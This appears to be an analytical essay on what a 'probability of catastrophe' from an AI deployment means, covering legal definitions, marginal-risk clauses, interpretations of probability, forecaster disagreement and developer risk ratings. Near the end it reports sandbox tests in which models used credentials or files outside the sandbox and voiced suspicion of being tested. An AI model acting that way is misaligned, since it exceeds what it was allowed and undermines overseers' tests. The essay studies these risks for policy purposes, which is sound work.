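The MIT survey covered about five years. The definitions in the California and New York acts set no period. Under the European code, signatories reviewing whether their policies are adequate have to consider how they expect to develop and release models over the next 12 months, but this planning period does not limit when the harm could occur. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year. Mistaking the 10% for a yearly figure would give a five-year chance of about 41%.

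Even with a fixed period, an assessor has to specify what must happen within it. A group might learn from a model how to make a pathogen, spend two years making it, and then release it. If the period is one year, this attack counts if only the use of the model has to fall within it, but not if the deaths do too. The difference is largest for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall.

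The requirement that the harm come from a single incident also excludes deaths that happen separately. GovAI mentions models that give people bad medical advice or assist suicide attempts. If a model contributed to 60 such deaths in a year, one at a time, they would not be a catastrophe under California's definition, although one accident with 60 deaths could qualify. The early print of New York's bill had no such requirement, so separate deaths might have counted together if they had met its other tests.

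California's definition concerns one developer's handling of a model, the European code concerns risks stemming from a model, and the survey concerned AI as a whole. A limit for each model allows more total risk as the number of models grows. If each model is allowed an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the combined chance is about 1% for ten models and about 9.5% for a hundred. It also isn't always clear what counts as one model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a limit for each set of weights would cover both together, while a limit for each product would allow twice the risk.

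Ziosi and colleagues describe a planning stage in older industries, in which an organisation sets the boundaries of the system, its likely users and the criteria for acceptable risk before anyone estimates the size of the risk. They point out that this is harder for the most advanced AI models, because what a model can do depends on the tools and other software that people connect to it. The European code calls for signatories to consider these additions as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

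### Compared with which world

A lot can depend on the baseline in developers' policies. A marginal risk clause lets a company weaken its safety measures when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, including six companies that consider rivals' models.

Some of the clauses that let companies loosen their safeguards have expanded over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the government. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press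 the US government to act. OpenAI added a clause with stricter conditions in April 2025. It would have to confirm rigorously that a competitor's model was dangerous and poorly protected, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic's stated reason was that its own model would increase the risk only slightly in such a case. OpenAI's policy noted that another company's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If a terrorist can get the same help from another model, a strict filter mainly inconveniences honest customers. GovAI finds this intuitively reasonable. It adds that a company may not want to be alone in spending time and money on strict measures, a motive that none of the policies mentions.

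GovAI first objects that developers have trouble assessing even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor's model is harder to judge because its developer may exaggerate its abilities in public and keep some of its safeguards secret. A company that misjudges those abilities or safeguards could lower its own safeguards for no good reason.

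Even if it judges correctly, the total risk of misuse stays the same only when attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Many attackers may use the best-known model, for example, so its safeguards matter even when a lesser-known model has none. For accidents, such as harm to users' mental health, there is even less reason to expect the total risk to stay the same, because it depends on how many people use poorly protected models.

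GovAI also finds little precedent for these clauses. An aircraft manufacturer would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport regulators do use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The closest parallel is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

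Laws differ on this baseline. In California, a risk from information that a model provides is not catastrophic if the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes the models behind chatbots. A company can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot. The European code does allow comparison with other models when it comes to security. A developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little. GovAI thinks it is less clear whether the EU's rules allow the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

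The code also allows lighter treatment for a model that is as safe as a reference model. But the developer must know the reference model well, and that model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. A competitor's badly protected model would seldom qualify.

### Two companies with the same model

The baseline causes the most trouble when two companies release equivalent models. Say that the yearly chance of an engineered virus is 20 in 10,000 if neither company releases a model without filters, and 70 in 10,000 if one of them does. If both do, it is still 70, because anybody who could misuse one model could just as well misuse the other. (These numbers are invented.)

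Each company can now truthfully report that its model adds no risk, given that the other is on the market, but the two models together add 50 in 10,000. If the companies release their models one after the other, the first model adds all 50 and the second adds none. If the first company then withdraws its model, the risk doesn't fall, and the second model now accounts for the 50.

Neither model would be critical under a literal reading of Meta's test, since the attack could occur without either one. But under California's test, if the attackers who get help split evenly between the two models, each model materially contributes to about half of their attacks, whatever the other company does.

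Two companies can get into this position by mistake. Suppose both start with strong filters. The first wrongly concludes that the second has weak ones and drops its own. The second sees this and drops its filters too. When the first company discovers its mistake, restoring its filters would no longer reduce the risk, so a policy based on marginal risk gives it no reason to do so. OpenAI's condition of remaining more protective than the competitor would stop the second company from weakening its filters to the first company's level, but would still let it give up most of its protection.

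Courts have faced a similar problem. GovAI gives the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other mines, but some courts would still hold each owner liable for failing to protect the worker. GovAI suggests that AI companies could be held liable in the same way, especially if they had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then weakened their safeguards because a competitor did.

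The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, divides such a total by averaging the risk each company adds over every order in which the companies could have released their models. Here it assigns 25 in 10,000 to each company. That might be a fair basis for a fine or an insurance premium, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to restore its filters, because doing so alone would not reduce the risk at all.

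The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company that controls only its own model has good reason to ask what difference that model makes while the competitor's is on sale. A regulator that can require filters from both companies needs to know that the two models together add 50. A company misleads the public or the regulator if it presents the figure for its own model as the combined figure.

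The two-company problem is also much less serious for some dangers. If a model escapes human control, it doesn't matter that another model could have escaped instead. GovAI gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If the risks are independent, two such models have a combined chance of nearly 2%, so each adds almost a full percentage point. The total could be higher if escaped models helped each other. A competitor's recklessness therefore does little to justify weakening measures against loss of control.

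### One deployment, four answers

Suppose company A already sells a powerful model, and company B releases an equivalent one. Two assessors agree on every number in the table below. The numbers are invented chances in 10,000 over one year, assuming at most one disaster in that year.

| | Disaster that kills 500 people | Disaster that kills 2 million people |
|---|---|---|
| With neither model on the market | 100 | 10 |
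| With only A's model | 150 | 16 |
| With both models | 160 | 17 |
| With both models, and B's model materially contributes | 40 | 5 |

B's model contributes to more disasters than it adds, because most of the people who misuse it would otherwise have misused A's. Here are four ways to state the "chance of catastrophe" from B's deployment:

1. The chance that B's model materially contributes, within a year, to an event that kills more than 50 people. This is 40 + 5, or 45 in 10,000.
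2. The same, but for an event that kills more than 1 million people. This is 5 in 10,000.
3. The increase in the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1 million people, compared with a world that has only A's model. This is 17 − 16, or 1 in 10,000.
4. The increase in the chance of such an event over five years from both companies' models, compared with a world that has neither. The yearly increase is 17 − 10, or 7 in 10,000, and over five years it comes to about 35 in 10,000.

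The highest answer is 45 times the lowest, even though the assessors have no disagreements. If B's limit were 10 in 10,000, the deployment would pass under the second and third definitions and fail under the first and fourth.

The definitions can also disagree about whether a risk has stayed constant. Suppose B loosens its filters, and some attackers switch from A's model to B's without becoming any more likely to succeed. The chance that B's model contributes to the larger disaster rises from 5 to 8 in 10,000, but the chance with both models on the market is still 17 in 10,000. B has raised the risk by 60% under the second definition but held it constant under the third and fourth.

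A written definition would remove all of these differences. Suppose the assessors agreed to report how much B's release would increase the chance of a single event killing more than 1 million people within the following year, given that A's model is already on sale. Both would then answer 1 in 10,000. The definition would have to avoid words such as "materially" or supply a test for them, because the assessors could otherwise agree on the wording and still classify the same attack differently. They would also need to choose a definition that suits the decision. The third definition is useful to B when it sets its own filters, and the fourth is useful to a government considering a rule for both companies. A definition would not settle a dispute about the table itself, such as whether the 17 should be 170.

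## What kind of probability it is, and whose

Suppose two assessors agree on exactly what event they are assessing. It must happen within a year of one deployment, kill at least 1,000 people, and be something that would not have happened without the model. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a statement like "the chance is 2%" true. On some of them, two people who both say "2%" may not mean the same thing, even though the figure sounds like a fact about the deployment, like its number of users.

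### Frequency and propensity

On the simplest account, a probability is a proportion, so "a 2% chance of catastrophe" is true if 2% of the deployments in some group ended in catastrophe. The logician John Venn held this view in 1876, and car insurers set prices in much the same way. A big advantage of this account is that anyone can check the answer by counting.

But a single deployment either ends in catastrophe or doesn't, so the proportion of catastrophes can only be 0% or 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this the problem of the single case. Even ten deployments can produce only multiples of 10%, so no group of ten could make "2%" true. Proportions can also mislead, since a fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten.

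Some frequentists therefore imagine repeating the deployment forever, and define the probability as the long-run proportion of repetitions that end in catastrophe. They have to decide what may vary between repetitions. If every customer and attacker does exactly the same thing each time, every repetition will probably end the same way. If the attackers may vary, the proportion depends on how they vary, and nobody has a rule for deciding how they should. Observed results can't determine the proportion either, since any finite run of results is compatible with any long-run proportion.

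Richard von Mises, who developed this view in the 20th century, accepted that single cases have no probability, and wrote that the "probability of death" of one person has no meaning. If he was right, "2%" means nothing when said of one deployment, and the critics of "constant risk" need no further argument. But then a patient who asks a surgeon about her own chance of surviving an operation is also asking a meaningless question, which is hard to believe.

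Propensity theories, which were designed partly for such cases, treat a probability as a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce a particular outcome. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce said that a die has a "would-be", a property like a person's habit. A single radium atom has a definite chance of decaying within a year, even if no others are present. By analogy, "2%" is true of a deployment if the whole arrangement of model, filters, customers and attackers has a tendency of that strength to end in catastrophe. This would give people who talk about "constant risk" the shared fact they need, because the tendency would exist even if every assessor were wrong about it.

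However, physicists have a theory that gives the probability that a radium atom will decay, and they can test it on trillions of identical atoms. Nobody has such a theory for a deployment. Part of a deployment does behave like a die, since a language model normally picks each word at random from probabilities it has computed, but the attackers don't behave this way.

The strength of the tendency also depends on how much of the situation we include. Suppose a criminal group has already stolen a password from one of the approved laboratories in the narrow plan. The tendency might be 2% given only the plan, and 60% given the theft as well. Given the exact physical state of the world on release day, it might be very close to 0% or 100%, if little of what follows is truly random. Anyone who believes in propensities has to say which of these tendencies belongs to "the deployment".

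### One deployment in three classes

A reference class is the set of cases from which someone estimates a probability. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many such sets, and the estimate depends on which one is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the proportion who reach 80 probably differs in each.

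A model release under the narrow plan has the same problem. It belongs to all three classes in the table below. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Class of past releases | Number | Led to a serious cyberattack | Rate of serious attacks | Chance of catastrophe by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 298 | 6 | 2% | 1 in 300 |
| Models sold only to approved customers | 48 | 0 | 0% | 1 in 50 |
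| Models that can find unknown software flaws unaided | 18 | 3 | 17% | 1 in 20 |

The chance of a serious attack is 2%, 0% or 17%, depending on the class. If none of these releases has ever caused a catastrophe, every class gives a catastrophe rate of zero, but few people would conclude that the risk is zero. Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has gone well *N* times in a row, the chance that it goes badly next time is 1/(*N* + 2). This gives a number above zero, but the number still depends on the choice of class, and varies by a factor of 15 in the last column.

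The narrowest class contains the cases most like this one, but very few of them. Suppose that only two past models could find flaws unaided and also went only to approved customers, and that neither caused a catastrophe. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 4, which is so high only because there are just two cases. A broad class provides much more data, but about releases that are not much like this one.

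Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem also affect propensities, degrees of belief and logical probabilities, though people often treat it as a difficulty for frequentists alone. An assessor can state "2%" as a personal degree of belief without mentioning a reference class, but the question of which class to use returns when somebody asks what the figure is based on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, whatever we take probability to be, the real difficulty is understanding which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief.

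The reference class problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions at once. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can reduce it efficiently in that setting, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A developer can use this for some parts of a deployment. If a filter rates a million requests as 2% likely to be malicious, staff can check whether about 20,000 of them were. They can't check a prediction about the whole deployment this way, because it happens only once.

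### Credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. On this account of probability, "2%" describes the assessor's belief rather than the deployment itself. Bruno de Finetti, one of the account's founders, explained credence through betting. Your credence in a catastrophe is 2% if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $2, a bet that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens.

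Someone who bets on a disaster may be unable to collect if they win. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Some philosophers therefore define a credence by the odds you consider fair, whether or not you would bet. They also measure the prizes by how much you value them instead of in money, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

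Some sets of credences don't make sense. Suppose you give a cyber catastrophe a 2% chance and a biological one 1%, are sure that they can't both happen, and yet give only a 2% chance to one or the other happening. Someone could buy a bet from you for $2 that pays $100 if either disaster happens, and sell you separate $100 bets on each disaster for $2 and $1. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and you lose a dollar. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. If your credences obey the laws of probability, they are called coherent, and nobody can do this to you.

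Coherence is a weak requirement, though. One assessor can coherently give a deployment a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and another can give it 99%, as long as each assessor's other opinions are consistent with their figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a theory which demands only coherence has no equivalent of truth to distinguish a good set of credences from a crazy one. Many philosophers therefore add rules. David Lewis held that if you know the objective chance of something, and have no inside information about the result, your credence should equal that chance. Others say that credences should match known frequencies. These rules are useful for coins and car accidents, but assessors of a deployment have no known chance to match and disagree about which frequency is relevant.

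People with different credences can still disagree about the same event. If one assessor's credence is 2% and another's is 0.2%, the first can pay the second $1 for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens, and both will expect to profit. At most one of them can be using their shared evidence well.

### What the evidence supports

Many people who say that a risk is 2% mean that 2% is the right answer given the evidence, rather than a description of their own state of mind. A detective can ask how strongly the evidence points to a suspect, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on the detective's opinion. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls this evidential probability. In his view, present evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even though everyone is irrationally certain of it. So a developer's staff could all be confident that a deployment is safe and be wrong about what their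 own tests support.

On this reading, "2%" is always relative to a body of evidence. A developer with unpublished tests and an outsider with only the published ones may both be right to give 2% and 5% respectively. If the developer publishes the tests, that difference should disappear.

A harder problem remains when everyone has the same evidence. Rudolf Carnap spent decades trying to work out, by something like logic, how much a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis. In his later system the answer depends on a number λ, which sets how slowly experience should change an initial assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. With two possible outcomes and *s* past releases, none of which caused a catastrophe, the chance that the next one does is

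(λ/2) / (*s* + λ).

For the 48 releases to approved customers, λ = 2 gives a probability of 2%, the same as Laplace's rule, while λ = 0.2 gives about 0.2% and λ = 20 gives about 15%. Assessors using these different values have all counted the same cases correctly, and no law of logic determines which value to use.

The assumption that outcomes are equally likely has its own difficulty. Imagine that an attacker has to get three requests past a filter, that each request gets through with the same chance *q*, and that the requests succeed or fail independently. The attack then succeeds with chance *q*³. An assessor who knows nothing about *q* might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes the chance of a successful attack 1/4. But that assessor knows nothing about *q*³ either. Treating every value of *q*³ as equally likely makes the chance 1/2. (Philosophers usually tell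 this story about a factory that makes cubes of unknown size, where the answer depends on whether one thinks in terms of length or volume.)

The philosopher Frank Ramsey doubted that such relations between evidence and hypothesis exist, because he couldn't detect them and other people disagreed about them. Williamson replies that we should resist demands for a definition that tells us how to measure evidential probability, and that it is sometimes best to theorize with a vague but powerful notion. That may be fair in philosophy, but if two assessors with the same test results put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and 15%, they can't use the notion to find out which of them has made a mistake.

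### The case against published estimates

People in the field often call the chance that AI will cause human extinction p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor complain in AI as Normal Technology that such figures are unreliable, and their underlying worry is about legitimacy. They say a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing models that anyone can download, a forecaster's guess doesn't give the people who lose out the explanation they deserve.

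Their main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting things like elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the graph. Experts near the top of their range gave figures at least 100 times as high as superforecasters near the bottom of theirs.

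Narayanan and Kapoor also read participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with few quantitative models. They call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and because a high p(doom) has become a way to signal membership in the AI safety community. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. The public can also misread the results. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

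Two writers criticize the same figures on different grounds in a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay. They have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims about climate change and nuclear power, and say they have no special knowledge of AI. They want people to examine the pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise. They think the debate focuses too much on extinction and misaligned AI, and too little on people who use AI to do harm.

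They call misalignment an incoherent idea, partly because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. They also note that a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because the world has too few usable warheads, though hundreds of millions of people might still die.

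The essay's points about misalignment and extinction are weak objections to estimating the probability of catastrophe from a single deployment. An assessor can estimate the chance of at least 1,000 deaths without using the word "misaligned", and someone who thinks extinction is the wrong standard can choose a lower one. Assessors can also meet the demand to examine pathways while still giving numbers, and a pathway is much easier to criticize when its defender has put a chance on each step.

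### The reply from credence

People who treat probability as credence accept that these figures are judgements, but reply that everyone makes such judgements anyway. Ramsey observed that every decision is, in a sense, a bet. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, gives the example of congressional hearings on AI. He says the hearings assume that the risks are big enough to matter, but it is very hard to find a speaker who states their starting belief. He wanted to make those beliefs public, even if all of them turned out to be wrong.

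A decision to release a model can imply a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the release would bring a benefit *b*, and a catastrophe would do harm *h* and has probability *p*. The release is worth it, on average, only if *b* is greater than *p* × *h*, which means *p* must be less than *b*/*h*. If the benefit is $20 billion and the harm is $1 trillion, a developer who accepts those values and releases the model is acting as if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%.

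This gives only an upper limit on the probability, and only to someone who already knows how the developer values the benefit and the harm. A developer who expects to bear only a hundredth of the harm would release the model whatever the risk, since *b*/*h* would then be 2 and a probability can't exceed 1. So we can't work out a company's credence just by watching what it releases.

Credences can also be informed by evidence, and forecasters can be scored once outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, though both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. These scores are good evidence that careful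 credences are more accurate than casual ones on questions a few years ahead. We can't use them to judge whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is more accurate, because the two groups had similar scores and the questions were about much more ordinary events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a common scoring rule gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the high end of their range, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance suffers an infinite penalty if it happens. They explain more exactly in a footnote that a forecaster scores best on average by reporting the average of the range, which can be well above the middle. Suppose you are 90% sure that a deployment's risk is 1 in 10,000 and 10% sure that it is 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, a hundred times the figure you think is most likely. But 1% is also the right number to use when deciding whether to release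 the model, since the 1 in 10 possibility is real, so a forecaster who reports it isn't exaggerating.

The pair also rely on judgements of probability themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that if forecasts are as unreliable as the pair say, they can't be confident about this either. The same reader asked why they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but don't also want policies that help if it is high. Their answer, given in a footnote, is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a respectable political principle but not evidence about the size of the risk.

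So the defenders are right that "2%" can be meaningful for a single deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has more force when a company tells a regulator or the public that a new plan is as safe as the old one. The company is then asking other people to accept its credence, and coherence alone is no reason for them to do so. Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, arguing that subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can also ask experts to express their uncertainty in forms other than a probability.

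### Sceptics and worriers

If "2%" is somebody's credence, it matters whose. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used an adversarial collaboration to investigate why people's credences about AI differ. In such a project, people who disagree work together to identify the reasons. The study recruited 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptical about the risk from AI: nine superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were experts who were worried about it, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community.

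For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

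| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The medians differed by a factor of 250 at the start and still by a factor of about 170 at the end. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six worriers who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the 2022 tournament, where neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

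Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main one, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups' disagreement also wasn't mostly about the next few years. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

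The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worrier). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worriers 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. But when asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worrier said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about when the danger would arrive.

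The remaining differences included broader beliefs about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worriers started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent one, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. They also differed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of such arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Agreeing on an event removes only the definitional differences, and moral ones shouldn't affect a probability.

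### Estimates from inside the companies

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, or AI smarter than the smartest people.

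The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports the optimists' reply that people and governments have usually fixed such problems as they appeared, as with the Y2K computer bug, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. The article's opening summary gives the period as "this decade", though Hubinger had written "within the next decade". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

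Such figures can change quickly. The blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives an estimate that had been 3.38% a year earlier. The blogger had first calculated about 37.5% from eleven separate claims, then cut this heavily because it seemed far too high.

Like the answers in the MIT survey, these numbers cover all AI worldwide, including systems that don't exist yet, rather than a single deployment. Two people could both give extinction a 10% chance over the next ten years and still differ by a factor of 100 about today's model. One might spread the danger evenly over a hundred major releases, which makes it about 1 in 1,000 for each. The other might expect almost all of the danger to come from superintelligent systems near the end of the decade, and give today's model 1 in 100,000. Conversely, a sceptic and a worrier from the 2023 project might give similar figures for a particular model if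 the worrier's fears are about its successors. These disagreements therefore support the critics of "constant risk" only indirectly. They show that well-informed people can discuss a defined event for weeks without coming to share a probability, but not how far apart the same people would be about a single release.

### What sharing a probability requires

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann on when people must share a probability. The theorem applies to rational people who update their beliefs by the laws of probability. If they have identical priors, and their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be the same. A prior is a probability before the evidence in question comes in. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone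 knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose two assessors start with a 20% credence that a filter has a serious hidden flaw. The first runs a test whose result is four times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't, and moves to 50%. The second runs an unrelated test whose result is four times as likely if the flaw doesn't exist, and moves to about 6%. They tell each other their new figures. Each knows that the other started at 20% and reasons correctly, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without seeing the test. The two results cancel out, and both assessors return to 20%.

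If the first assessor had started at 20% and the second at 0.2%, and both saw a test result four times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't, the first would move to 50% and the second to about 0.8%. Neither would have made a mistake in reasoning, and they could discuss that result indefinitely without agreeing. They would need much more evidence, and they would both have to accept how strong it is.

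The participants in the 2023 project knew about each other's views and still disagreed widely, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. Different priors are the most natural explanation, because the two groups had such different views of how the world usually works. But some participants may also have doubted that the other side was reasoning well, which would violate the condition that everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

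*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts about whether people in real disagreements have identical priors, and adds that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. The second difficulty is serious for AI companies because a developer with a product to sell has a reason to state a low probability of catastrophe. A reviewer who suspects this can't treat the stated probability as a summary of the developer's evidence, even if both started with the same prior.

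People with different priors can still share a probability by deferring to the same expert. If everyone in a town trusts the local weather forecaster, they may all adopt the forecaster's 10% chance of rain, whatever they thought before. They have good reason to, because they can compare years of forecasts with the weather. No assessor of AI deployments has a comparable record on catastrophes, so a sceptic and a worrier would probably defer to different people.

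## What developers and reviewers mean when they call a risk low

In practice, the closest thing to a shared estimate of a particular model's risk is a rating in words, which the developer publishes and an outside reviewer accepts or disputes. Anthropic has published such ratings since October 2025, and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of them. The two often agree on the word, but it is less clear that they mean the same level of risk by it.

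### Five ratings in thirteen months

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman describes the work, which took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report covering nine pathways to disaster. Bowman's team found that the models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The rating therefore applied to the models as Anthropic used and monitored them, and would not carry over to the same weights if they were used carelessly.

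In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached almost the same verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. That month's edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers sabotage and three other dangers. It rates the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by Anthropic's models and from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates help with new kinds of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

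Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk then rose. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Help Net Security reports that the rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November was also "low".

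| Date | Main models assessed | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

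Anthropic said the risk rose in April but still called it "very low". Its rating stayed at "low" between August and November, while one relevant measurement fell by more than 90%. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The risk may not have fallen nearly as much, because the newer model is more capable and also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Even so, a developer's promise to stay at "low" would do little to hold risk constant.

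A change of wording can also mean less than it seems to. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" in August, it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the cybersecurity side of the report, says automated research stayed at "low", although February's table rated it "very low". Readers' confusion is understandable, because the sentence under February's table calls all four risks low.

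Anthropic has revised a rating after the fact. For eleven months, it ran contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, there were 133 million of these exchanges, and the company downgraded its February rating when it disclosed them. Finding the gap changed Anthropic's evidence but not how dangerous the deployment had been in February, so the February rating must have been a credence. It was also about the wrong deployment plan, since the plan included filters that part of the real deployment lacked.

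### What the words refer to

None of the four ratings in February's table has a probability attached, and the numbers that do appear in these documents measure other things. For example, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each of its training tasks from 0 to 100 to check that they didn't encourage models to seek power. No task scored above 18, apart from a few on which the grader failed to run. These scores aren't probabilities, and Anthropic describes the exercise as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition.

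METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also gives no number for the pilot rating. It explains "very low but not negligible" as meaning that the models do not pose "a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes, and both of those phrases are vague too.

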